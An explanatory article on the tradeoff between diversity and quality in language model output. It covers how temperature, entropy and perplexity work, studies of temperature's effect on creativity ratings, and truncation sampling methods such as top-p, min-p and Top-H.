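# Diversity versus quality in language model output: the creativity-coherence tradeoff and how it is measured

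## What do diversity, creativity and coherence mean for a language model's output?

Large language models produce text by predicting, one step at a time, what is likely to come next. A model asked twice for a story will usually return two different stories, because every step involves a random draw. When the randomness is set low, the stories are similar and often flat. Raising it makes them more varied, until at some point the sentences stop making sense. This tension matters most in open-ended tasks such as fiction and brainstorming, where no single answer is right and sameness is itself a fault. Researchers call it the quality-diversity tradeoff, or the tradeoff between creativity and coherence. The two names are not equivalent, and the difference affects how to read almost every experiment on the subject.

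### How a model writes

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model continuing the phrase "So long and thanks for". The network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. For simplicity, the textbook uses a vocabulary of four words, with scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all four, which gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the longer text through the network to get new scores. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks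 the end.

A sampling method is the rule for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Jurafsky and Martin describe its output as generic and often repetitive, and the same prompt always yields the same text. Drawing tokens in proportion to their probabilities gives more varied text, but it occasionally picks a token that makes no sense. Most of the vocabulary makes no sense at any given point, and although each of these tokens is very improbable, together they hold a noticeable share of the probability. If one draw in a hundred picked such a token, a 300-token story would have only about a 5 percent chance of containing none. One bad token can also lead to others, because each token becomes part of the context for the next.

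Temperature, a number T, controls how adventurous the draw is. The program divides every logit by T before applying the softmax. This amounts to raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 again:

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

The effect is easiest to see in the odds between two tokens, because the rescaling cancels out. If one token is 81 times as probable as another, the odds shrink to their square root, 9 to 1, at T = 2 and to their fourth root, 3 to 1, at T = 4. At T = 0.5 they grow to their square, 6,561 to 1. In the four-word example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at T = 0.5 and to 0.95 at T = 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. At T = 10, all four words have probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27.

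Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, and it uses no information beyond their probabilities. Increasing it raises the probability of two equally unlikely tokens by the same amount, even if one would make a fresh image and the other a blunder. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how quickly the probability of a blunder can grow. The prompt describes a rainbow as the result of the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something, and the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3 percent at T = 1 but only 34.4 percent at T = 3. The six candidates listed in the paper hold 99.9 percent of the probability at T = 1 and about 54 percent at T = 3, so the share held by the rest of the vocabulary rises from about 0.1 percent to about 46 percent. This growth is why there is interest in truncation, which removes unlikely tokens from the candidates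 before the draw.

### Entropy and perplexity

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p_i it equals

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

and the unit is the bit. It is zero when one outcome is certain. *N-gram Language Models* (2025), another chapter of the same textbook, illustrates it with a race between eight horses. If all eight are equally likely to win, the entropy is 3 bits. If their chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and four times 1/64, it is 2 bits. Raising 2 to the power H gives a more intuitive figure, an effective number of equally likely choices: eight horses in the even race, four in the lopsided one. By the same conversion the draw after "So long and thanks for" is worth about 3.4 equally likely words at T = 1 and about 2.5 at T = 0.5.

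The same conversion works on finished text. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports counts of country names, sports and occupations in 20,000 samples for OLMo, an open model with public training data, and converts the counts into effective numbers of choices. In all three categories, the training text had the widest range, followed by plain random sampling, nucleus sampling (a truncation method) and greedy decoding. So this model's output was already less varied than its training text before anyone lowered the temperature or cut off unlikely tokens, and the more cautious sampling rules reduced variety further.

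Perplexity is related to entropy, but it measures how predictable a particular text is to a particular model, whereas entropy describes the distribution before a token is drawn. For a text of N tokens to which the model gives the total probability P, the perplexity is P^(−1/N). The textbook's example is a language with three words, "red", "blue" and "green". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on the text "red red red red blue". A model that gives "red" 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the same text, because it gave most of the words a high probability. Low perplexity is desirable when a model has to predict other people's writing. In generated text it means only that the text was predictable, so the dullest greedy output also has very low perplexity.

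### Three things that go by the name of diversity

Papers on language models apply the word "diversity" to at least three different quantities.

One kind of diversity is the variety of wording within a single text, or lexical diversity. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared GPT models on this measure with human writers of different educational levels, including first- and second-language writers. One model's lexical diversity was well above the others', but the models looked much alike when compared with the human texts.

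Another kind of diversity is the difference among several answers that one model gives to the same prompt. *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses this sense when it calls a model diverse for producing a broad set of outputs. Temperature affects this kind of diversity most directly, and it is the best reading of "diversity" when the word appears without a qualifier in discussions of sampling. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) lists studies that compare sets of responses, captions, translations and paraphrases in this way.

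Diversity can also mean the difference among the answers of many models, or among the texts that many users get. *The One-Word Census* (2026) examines conformity in the answers of 105 language models. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) uses 31 prompts such as "Name a color" and "Name a dinosaur", each in a fresh conversation at temperature 1, and varies only the clause that specifies the format of the reply.

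These quantities can vary independently. A model that returned the same richly worded story every time would score well on vocabulary but zero on variation between answers. If ten models each had a fixed favorite color, and no two shared the same one, each model would show no variety but the group would show a good deal. The reverse case is perhaps more worrying for culture at large. Every model might offer its own user a decent range of stories, while all the models draw on the same range. A result about one of these quantities is therefore weak evidence about the others.

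Each of them also applies to both form and content. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) separates variety in vocabulary and sentence patterns from variety in meaning. Ten retellings of one plot in different words differ in form but hardly at all in content, yet they will score as diverse on a measure that counts words.

Training shapes diversity, creativity and coherence before any sampling method is applied. Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant, often using human preferences between pairs of answers. In mode collapse, a model's answers concentrate on one or a few typical responses. Raising the temperature does little to fix a severe case. If the odds of a model answering "blue" rather than some other color are 999 to 1, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 still leaves them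 at about 32 to 1.

### Creativity, novelty and coherence

Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is both new and valuable. The *Creativity* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2023) notes that this view is common enough in psychology to be called "the standard definition", and refers to Runco and Jaeger's 2012 article for an overview. Psychologists variously describe the value condition as usefulness, effectiveness, fit, or appropriateness to the task. The condition is needed because a meaningless string of letters can also be new. Kant made much the same point in 1790 when he allowed for "original nonsense".

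Some theorists add a third condition. The philosopher Margaret Boden asks that a creative idea be "new, surprising, and valuable", and Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, also argues for three criteria, while granting that the two-part version is by far the most common. Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to their creator from ideas that are new in history. This distinction has practical importance for language models because novelty always needs a stated reference. A sentence may be unlike anything else the model produced for a prompt and still be a line from a published novel. Value needs a reference too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Creativity* notes that what counts as novel and effective depends on the time, the culture and the person judging.

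Coherence is part of a text's value. A text is coherent if it is logically consistent, its parts connect and it fits its prompt. For stories, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, separate "cohesion", which covers objective features such as well-connected sentences and characters who behave appropriately, from "coherence", which is how easily a reader can follow the story and tell what it is about. They treat both as necessary for creativity, along with novelty and typicality. A text is typical if it is recognizable as a story. Coherence is also only one part of quality, which is how good a single output is by some stated judge or score, so an entirely coherent story can still be poor because it is tedious.

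Under the two-part definition, coherence is part of creativity for most writing tasks, so incoherent text is not creative, however unexpected it is. Peeperkorn and colleagues observe that equating creativity with randomness would imply that "noise is the most interesting thing one can create". The tradeoff is therefore between coherence and randomness or novelty, rather than between coherence and creativity. If more randomness increases novelty and reduces coherence, creativity in this sense should be highest at an intermediate level of randomness.

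The philosophers Alison Hills and Alexander Bird reject the value condition. They imagine a torture device that kills its victims too quickly to serve its purpose, and argue that it may be creative even though it is no good even as a torture device. If they are right, incoherence alone would not stop a text from being creative. But they also require a creative thing to come about in the right way, and it is hard to see why a random draw would meet that requirement. Their objection therefore gives little support to the idea that increasing randomness makes output more creative.

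Many papers on language models still write "creativity" where they mean novelty or diversity. Nguyen and colleagues open with "the trade-off between creativity and coherence" and one paragraph later call the same problem the quality-diversity tradeoff. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) are more careful in *AlienBench*, where they cite the two-part definition but state that they measure only novelty. They asked ten models to describe alien creatures and counted how many of ten biological features differed in kind from those of Earth animals. A creature that rolls counts as a departure, but one with six legs does not. Ministral 3 14B, a small model with downloadable weights, averaged 6.55 out of 10, compared with 5.14 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.28 for GPT-6 Luna. They warn that high scores do not indicate more coherent or better-written descriptions, so the ranking should not be read as one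 of creative ability.

### The Pareto frontier

A single score obscures the tradeoff between diversity and quality, so the two are usually plotted on a chart, with diversity on the horizontal axis, quality on the vertical axis and a point for each setting of a model. For example, on 10-point scales, setting A might score 2 for diversity and 9 for quality, B 5 and 8, C 7 and 5, and D 4 and 6. B is better than D on both measures, so there is no reason to choose D. Among A, B and C, any gain in diversity lowers quality. These three form the Pareto frontier, the set of settings where neither score can be improved without reducing the other.

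Going from A to B moves along the frontier. This trade of three points of diversity for one of quality may be sensible, but anyone who can adjust the temperature could have made it. The tradeoff eases only when the frontier shifts outwards. A new method that reached diversity 7 with quality 7 would shift it, because it would beat C on quality without being less diverse.

In practice the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a new method scores 6 on diversity and 6.5 on quality, which is halfway along the straight line from B to C. The old method might well get the same scores at a temperature between those two settings. If nobody has tested that temperature, the new method may look like an addition to the frontier only because no setting on the chart beats it on both measures. To rule this out, researchers have to try many settings of both methods and compare the whole curves.

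The curve also depends on who or what assigns the scores. Quality scores now often come from an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen list biases that earlier studies found in such judges, including a preference for longer answers and for the judge's own writing. A method that only makes stories longer could therefore appear to move the frontier outwards.

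## Does raising the temperature make a model more creative?

Raising the temperature makes a model's outputs more varied, but there is much less evidence that it makes any single output more creative. Very low and very high temperatures both produce bad text, for different reasons.

### Why the most probable text is bad

In open-ended writing, a model's most probable text is not the best it can write, even though the model learns by assigning high probability to what people wrote. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed this in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, the openings of web pages to continue for up to 200 tokens. One of their methods was beam search, which extends many candidate texts side by side and keeps those with the highest total probability. In one example, the opening described scientists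 who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With 32 candidates, beam search soon reached the name of a Mexican university and kept repeating it. With 64 or more, it tended to end the text at once. Each added token multiplies the total probability by a number below 1, so an empty continuation can be more probable than any sensible one.

The repetition sustains itself because a phrase becomes more probable each time it is repeated. Holtzman and colleagues found this for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones. Only an improbable token can break the loop. Greedy decoding never picks one, and sampling at a low temperature seldom does.

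In human writing, the probability that the model assigns to each word varies a good deal, whereas beam search produces text that is predictable throughout. Measured by perplexity, text generated by maximizing probability was more predictable than human text, and text sampled at T = 1 was less predictable. At T = 1, the unicorns became "cattle called Bolivian Cavalleros", and a professor discussed their lunch with Sky News. GPT-2's output was therefore too unpredictable even when its probabilities were left unaltered.

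### Why high temperatures end in nonsense

Holtzman and colleagues attribute the incoherence to the "unreliable tail", their term for the tens of thousands of improbable tokens. A higher temperature makes these tokens more probable, and a longer text is more likely to include one. In the earlier example, a 1 percent chance of a bad token at each step gave a 300-token story about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of containing none. Lowering the chance per token to 0.1 percent raises that figure to about 74 percent (0.999^300), but for a 3,000-token story it is still only about 5 percent. A temperature that works for a slogan may therefore be too high for a chapter.

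The calculation treats errors as independent, but in practice they cluster because one bad token tends to lead to others. Clustering does not change the chance of a completely clean text, as long as the 1 percent is the error rate when the text so far has no errors. It makes the damage after the first error much worse. But a capable model can often continue coherently after an odd word, so many improbable tokens do no lasting harm.

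Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026), in *Before and After Temperature*, measured how temperature changes the probabilities of a model's next tokens. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta with downloadable weights, 500 creative prompts (story openings, requests for unusual uses of an object, and scenes to continue) at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. At each step, they took the smallest set of tokens that held 90 percent of the model's original probability and calculated how much that set held after the temperature was applied. It held 100 percent at T = 0.3, 98 percent at 0.8 and 87 percent at 1.5, so at the highest temperature about 13 percent of the probability was outside this set of plausible tokens.

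The true leak was probably much larger. At T = 1.5, Parupudi and colleagues recorded only the 200 most probable tokens at each step, plus the one drawn, and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. But in 88 percent of steps, the token drawn was not among the top 200. At T = 0.8, where they recorded the top 100, the token drawn was outside that group in 0.09 percent of steps.

Compounding probably accounts for part of this. At T = 1.5, the model's probabilities before temperature scaling were also spread over far more tokens than at the lower settings, even at the steps where the model was most certain. Temperature can affect those probabilities only through the text already written, which by then provided little basis for predicting the next token.

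Studies of other subjects suggest that problems in recent chat models start at temperatures somewhere between 1.5 and 2. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), some responses at temperatures of about 1.6 and above began normally but drifted into odd symbols and fragments of other languages. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), which simulates shoppers' choices, reports nonsensical answers above 1.8. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), most models were incoherent at 2.0. At 1.5, the models with downloadable weights no longer produced gibberish, but the researchers still had to skip more than 70 percent of the responses, largely because they were in the wrong format.

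The consumer study typically found that fewer than 5 percent of responses from OpenAI's models were degenerate, and it repeated the question whenever it got one. This is reasonable in a simulated survey, but in a study of creativity it would hide how often a high temperature produces degenerate responses.

### Readers' ratings at seven temperatures

Peeperkorn and colleagues tested the common claim that temperature is "the creativity parameter". They varied only the temperature, using one model, Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, and one prompt, "Write a story." To stop the model from opening with small talk, they began its reply with the words "Here it is:". They used the greedy output as the exemplar, a reference story to compare the others with. They generated stories at seven evenly spaced temperatures from 0.001 to 2.0. The lowest setting yielded only one story besides the exemplar, and the other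 six yielded five each, for a total of 31.

Thirty-six people, most of them with little experience of writing or reviewing fiction, each rated five of these stories on five-point scales. They knew that a language model had written the stories but not that the temperature varied. They judged novelty and typicality by comparing each story with the exemplar, and cohesion and coherence from the story alone. They rated coherence by how difficult the story was to follow, so a higher number meant a less coherent story.

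| Rating | Change per unit of temperature | Standard error | Significant at 5 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.31 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Typicality | −0.10 | 0.12 | No |
| Cohesion | −0.18 | 0.11 | No |
| Difficulty of following the story | +0.24 | 0.12 | Yes, narrowly |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased novelty by about 0.6 points and difficulty by about 0.5. The stories were still generally easy to read, with an average difficulty of 2.1 out of 5. Peeperkorn and colleagues conclude that novelty trades off against coherence, and that temperature influences creativity far less than people commonly believe.

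The paper describes temperature's correlation with novelty as weak and with coherence as moderate, but both labels probably overstate its importance. They are based on how much of the variation in ratings the statistical model explains, 39 percent for novelty and 65 percent for coherence, and these figures include differences between participants. In the same analysis, the model explains almost as much with predictors that have no significant link to the rating, reaching 34 percent for novelty with similarity in meaning to the exemplar and 63 percent for coherence with perplexity. The slopes in the table, which are shallow, are a better guide to temperature's effect.

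The researchers also generated 100 stories at each temperature and used a computer to measure how much each differed from the exemplar. The wording already differed markedly at the second-lowest temperature, 0.334, and temperatures above 1 did not necessarily add more variety. The stories' meanings overlapped heavily across temperatures. A higher temperature made a small sample more likely to include something unusual, but it did not lead the model to produce a new range of stories. Later research on why models tell such similar stories supports this conclusion.

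The study is limited because it used one prompt and one model from 2023, and its raters agreed only moderately, least of all about novelty. For comparisons with other work, it matters more that the program could choose only among the 50 most probable tokens at every step. Peeperkorn and colleagues considered this necessary because text otherwise deteriorates quickly, especially at high temperatures. But the cutoff excludes the improbable tokens that are the main danger of a high temperature, which is probably why their stories at T = 2 were still readable.

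### Two studies from 2026

Parupudi and colleagues also asked which of their three temperatures gave the most creative response. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the three responses to each of the 500 prompts. Counting ties, GPT-4o put T = 0.8 first on 293 prompts and T = 0.3 first on 217, while Gemini put T = 0.8 first on 321 and T = 0.3 first on 248. The judges put T = 1.5 last in all but one of their 1,000 rankings. Three human raters, who ranked the responses to 150 of the prompts, also put T = 1.5 last almost every time. They ranked the other two temperatures almost equally, with average ranks within 0.05 of each other for every rater.

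Creativity ratings rise and then fall as temperature increases, as the standard definition of creativity would predict, but the two changes are uneven. The fall is steep, while the rise is slight for the LLM judges and close to zero for the human judges. The study tested no temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5, so the best setting could lie in that range.

The design favors the cooler settings to some extent. The judges had explicit instructions to penalize incoherence and switches between languages. The human raters, who had co-written the paper but did not know the temperatures, followed the same rule of putting coherence first. I doubt that more lenient instructions would have changed the rank of the text at 1.5, because it had broken down so badly.

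The paper's main result is that one property of the token probabilities predicts the creativity ranking with a correlation of 0.918, against about 0.75 for standard measures such as perplexity. This is less informative than it looks, because the property has the same value at temperatures 0.3 and 0.8 and differs only at 1.5. Any such measure has a correlation of 0.866 when the judges put 1.5 last and rank the other two in either order, and 1 when they tie the other two. Perplexity is lower at 0.3 than at 0.8, so its correlation is 1 when the judges prefer 0.3 but only 0.5 when they prefer 0.8, or 0.75 on average if their preferences are evenly split. The new measure detects broken text well but does not indicate which of two readable texts is more creative, as the paper partly acknowledges.

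Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, report a result that seems more encouraging. They used 300 problems in each of three areas: practical problems to solve with everyday objects, research ideas, and stories that had to connect a given beginning and ending. A model built up its answer in steps. At each step it produced ten candidates for the next one, and a program grouped the candidates by meaning and calculated the entropy over the groups. This entropy rose with temperature across models. LLM judges then scored how well the finished answers fulfilled the task, and the scores showed no visible relationship with temperature, so the extra variety did not appear to make the answers worse.

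The experiment does not show that a text can have both the variety of the candidates and the quality of the final answer, because the two scores describe different texts. The entropy is calculated from all ten candidates, whereas the finished answer contains only the most probable continuation at each step. If the program picks that continuation from the ten candidates, it rejects most of the bad ones. Even if half of the candidates were bad, all ten would be bad only about once in a thousand steps, and a bad candidate would usually lose to a good one because it contains improbable tokens. The program also excluded the least probable tokens by sampling only from the top 90 percent of the probability at each token.

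The three studies' findings seem to conflict on how much a high temperature reduces coherence, and the amount of filtering accounts for much of the difference.

| Study | Tokens that could enter the judged text | Effect of high temperature on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Parupudi and colleagues | The whole vocabulary | Collapse at 1.5 |
| Peeperkorn and colleagues | The 50 most probable at each step | Slight loss of coherence up to 2.0 |
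| Tan and colleagues | The top 90 percent of probability, then only the most probable continuation | None visible |

The models, tasks and judges also differed, so this explanation is plausible but not established by a controlled comparison. It also leaves open whether newer truncation methods preserve benchmark accuracy at high temperatures.

The findings on novelty conflict less. As temperature rose, stories differed more from a default story, and sets of ten candidates varied more in meaning. Neither result measures the creativity of a single response, which barely changed between temperatures of 0.3 and 0.8. A somewhat higher temperature may well help someone who reads ten drafts and keeps the best, but someone who takes the first draft is likely to gain little.

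### Commercial models are losing the setting

Researchers can no longer repeat these experiments on some of the strongest commercial models. Anthropic removed the controls in stages, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that let developers set temperature or top-p but not both. The next was Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, that model and later Opus models return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Claude Sonnet 5 does the same. For its newest models, Anthropic tells developers in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* to omit all three settings, and some values still cause an error. OpenAI also restricts these settings on its reasoning models.

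Anthropic gives no reason for the change. It recommends using prompting to guide the model and notes that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. Developers can still adjust a setting called effort, but it doesn't replace a control over randomness. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that effort controls how deeply the model thinks before it answers, along with speed and cost.

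One possible reason is that errors compound. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so a small error rate per token has many more chances to do harm. The consumer study offers a hint of this. It switched to a version of Grok without reasoning because degenerate text from the advanced reasoning models made data collection infeasible. But this is one observation about another company's models, and Anthropic may have had different motives.

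The main loss for research on the tradeoff is that a model with a fixed temperature gives only one point per prompt on the chart of diversity against quality, rather than the curve researchers could plot by varying the temperature. They therefore cannot check whether a new method beats simply changing the temperature. Such comparisons now require older commercial models or models with downloadable weights, and the results may not carry over to the systems most people use.

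Experiments can also give false results when a service ignores the requested temperature. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies, ignores the removed settings for Claude Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behavior for Claude Sonnet 5. An experiment that requested five temperatures through OpenRouter would collect five samples from the same setting, and researchers would naturally conclude that temperature has no effect on creativity. Anyone who gets that result from a recent Claude model should first check that the setting reached the model.

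## How do sampling methods cut out bad words while keeping variety?

A truncation method ranks the tokens by probability, keeps those above a cutoff point in the list and sets the probabilities of the rest to zero. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and samples the next token from them. Almost all the methods in use work this way and differ only in where they place the cutoff. A cutoff too far down the list lets in bad words, while one too far up removes good words and makes the text repetitive. No fixed position suits every step, because the number of words that fit can range from one to hundreds.

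### Why models give bad words any probability

Training penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. This penalty has no upper limit, so ruling a word out completely is disastrous if the word ever turns up. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, argue that models hedge against this by giving every word a little probability. They describe the model's distribution as a mixture:

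P_model = λ · P_true + (1 − λ) · Q

A language model's distribution can be viewed as a mixture of the distribution of real text, which has most of the weight, and a nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary. On this view, truncation tries to remove the nearly uniform part and recover the words that real text might contain. Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the damage this part does with a much simpler model, which predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four. Mixed with a uniform distribution, the model wrote passable text until it drew a word outside its counts, then wrote nonsense because it had never seen the resulting sequence.

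*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in real text. But no threshold is guaranteed to keep every legitimate word, because a legitimate word can be arbitrarily rare.

### Top-k and top-p

Top-k sampling draws each token from the k most probable ones. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used it with k = 10 to write stories, because beam search produced stock phrases and unrestricted sampling introduced very unlikely words. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, uses k = 40 by default.

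Top-k's weakness is that it keeps the same number of words at every step. After the rainbow prompt, where "light" has 98.3 percent of the probability, k = 40 still leaves 39 alternatives. In an open-ended sentence, the same limit may exclude hundreds of reasonable words. Holtzman and colleagues add that rescaling the remaining probabilities makes any bad candidates that survive the cut more likely than before.

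"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" proposed top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, usually 0.9 or 0.95. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, p = 0.9 keeps the first three. The set shrinks when a few tokens hold most of the probability and grows when the probability is spread more evenly.

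Top-p can still cut too much when one word dominates. GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so top-p at 0.95 allows no other continuation. Similarly, "is" has a probability of 0.96 after "My name", so top-p excludes "was". Hewitt and colleagues point out that a discarded word can have a probability of almost 1 − p, which is high in a vocabulary of 50,000. When the distribution is flat, top-p can keep too many tokens, because it has to add even poor ones until their total probability reaches p. A high temperature worsens this by flattening the distribution at every step.

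### Min-p, a rainbow and a battle

Min-p sets its threshold relative to the most probable token. It multiplies that token's probability by a base value and keeps every token at or above the result:

keep token i if p_i ≥ p_base × p_max

Nguyen and colleagues, who introduced the method, recommend a base between 0.05 and 0.1. Their rainbow example, with figures in percentages, shows how the method differs from top-p at T = 3.

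| Next word | T = 1 | T = 3, no cut | T = 3, min-p 0.1 | T = 3, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| light | 98.3 | 34.4 | 80.9 | 38.2 |
| sunlight | 1.3 | 8.1 | 19.1 | 9.0 |
| water | 0.1 | 3.4 | 0 | 3.8 |
| sunshine | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0 | 3.2 |
| a | 0.05 | 2.7 | 0 | 3.0 |
| moisture | 0.05 | 2.7 | 0 | 3.0 |
| All other words | about 0.1 | about 46 | 0 | about 40 |

The min-p threshold is 0.1 × 34.4 = 3.44 percent. "Water" falls just below it, so min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight". Top-p adds words until they total 90 percent of the probability, and the six listed words total only 54 percent. No unlisted word is more likely than "moisture", so top-p needs at least 14 more words, and probably far more. About two in five draws then produce one of these unlisted words.

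The second example is a fantasy story that breaks off after "The battle that ensued", where many words could come next. The most likely, "was", has a probability of 70.3 percent at T = 1 but only 11.9 percent at T = 3, so the threshold drops to 1.19 percent. All six listed words pass ("was", "lasted", "between", "left", "would" and "seemed"), but they account for just 54 percent of the draws. The remaining draws go to at most about 25 other words that also pass. The same setting therefore allows two words in the first example and up to about 30 in the second.

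Min-p loosens as the temperature rises. Temperature T replaces the ratio between two tokens' probabilities with its T-th root, so a token passes if its original probability is at least p_base^T times that of the top token. With a base of 0.1, a token needs at least a tenth of the top token's original probability at T = 1, but only a thousandth at T = 3. The rule is strict at T = 1, where it keeps only "was" and "lasted" in the battle example, while top-p at 0.9 keeps four words.

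Min-p's weakness is that it bases its threshold only on the top token's probability. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 80, 7, 3, 2 and 1 percent. Min-p at 0.1 sets a threshold of 8 percent and keeps only the first token, discarding 20 percent of the probability, whereas top-p at 0.9 keeps the first three. In *Top-H Decoding*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2025) object that two distributions with the same top probability get the same threshold, even if one has a few strong alternatives and the other has many weak ones.

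Top-p and min-p can also trap a text in a repetition loop, because they remove the improbable tokens that could break it. Plain sampling keeps those tokens, so there is always some chance of escape. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) gives the exact conditions for a permanent loop at T = 1. Top-p causes one when the repeating token's probability reaches p, and min-p does so when that token is more than 1/p_base times as probable as the runner-up.

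### Top-H

Top-H limits the entropy of the draw itself. Let p be the model's distribution and q the distribution after cutting and rescaling. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues look for the set of tokens that solves this problem:

minimize JSD(p, q) subject to H(q) ≤ α · H(p)

H is entropy, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how different two distributions are. It is the mean of their distances from their average, and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. The method aims to stay as close as possible to the model's probabilities while keeping no more than a fixed share of the model's uncertainty.

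The problem simplifies because rescaling treats all surviving tokens alike. If they hold a total probability Γ, each one's probability grows by the same factor, 1/Γ, and every other probability becomes zero. The individual probabilities then cancel out of the divergence, which leaves

JSD = 1 + ½ [Γ log₂ Γ − (1 + Γ) log₂ (1 + Γ)]

The divergence falls steadily from 1 bit to 0 as Γ rises from 0 to 1, so minimizing it means keeping as much probability as the entropy limit allows.

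Even this version is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues prove this by showing that any method that solves it would also solve a version of the subset-sum problem, a standard hard problem about picking numbers that add up to a target. Trying every combination is impractical because 15 tokens already have 32,768 subsets, and each additional token doubles that number.

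Top-H instead uses a greedy shortcut, adding tokens from most to least probable and recalculating the entropy of their rescaled probabilities each time. When the entropy exceeds the limit, it drops the last token and stops. Entropy always rises with each token added in this order, so the process stops before it includes the whole vocabulary. The extra computation added about 4 percent to the time per token on an 8-billion-parameter model and less than 1 percent on a 70-billion-parameter one.

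If four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, their entropy is 1.75 bits. Top-H's recommended setting, α = 0.4, limits the entropy of the words it keeps to 40% of that, or 0.7 bits. The first word alone has an entropy of zero. Adding the second gives rescaled probabilities of two thirds and one third, with an entropy of 0.918 bits, which is over the limit, so Top-H keeps only the first word. Top-p at 0.9 keeps all four, because the first three add up to only 0.875. Min-p at 0.1 also keeps all four, because they are all above its threshold of 0.05.

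A small change to this case shows that the greedy method can miss the best solution. At α = 0.42 the limit is 0.735 bits. The greedy method still stops at the first word, which has probability 0.5. But the first word and one of the two least likely words together have an entropy of 0.722 bits, so that pair is allowed, and it holds a probability of 0.625. The greedy choice is arguably still more sensible, because the pair skips a word with probability 0.25 in favor of one with probability 0.125. The formal problem counts only the total probability kept, not which words carry it. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues compared the greedy set with the best set from an exhaustive search on 20 prompts, with only the top 15 tokens as candidates, and found that the greedy set held nearly as much probability.

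A greater concern is how much top-H removes when many words are equally good. If 32 words are equally likely, their entropy is 5 bits and the limit is 0.4 times that, or 2 bits, so top-H keeps only four of them. Min-p would keep all 32. The value of 0.4 gave the best average of an LLM judge's scores for creativity and coherence in a test on 50 prompts, so another task might need a looser limit.

### Eta sampling, Mirostat and Entropy Equilibrium Sampling

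Eta sampling, from Hewitt and colleagues, keeps every token whose probability exceeds a threshold η:

η = min(ε, √ε · e^(−H))

The entropy H is in natural units, so e^H is the effective number of choices. With ε = 0.0009, the threshold stays at 0.0009 until there are more than about 33 effective choices, then falls in inverse proportion to that number. At 10,000 effective choices, it is 0.000003. This keeps both the alternatives to "Trump" and the thousands of words that can follow "The". But a higher temperature raises the entropy, which lowers the threshold as the tail grows. Nguyen and colleagues also found that evaluations took 5 minutes at T = 0.7 and 30 minutes at T = 1.5, and failed at T = 2. The formula needs little computation, so the slowdown and failure probably came from the software.

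Mirostat (Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) adjusts its cutoff as it generates text. It defines a token's surprise as −log₂ of its probability, so a token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits. A text's average surprise is the logarithm of its perplexity. The user sets a target for this average, and the cap on surprise starts at twice the target. At each step, Mirostat calculates how many tokens the cap allows and draws one of them. It then lowers the cap if the token's surprise was above the target and raises it if the surprise was below.

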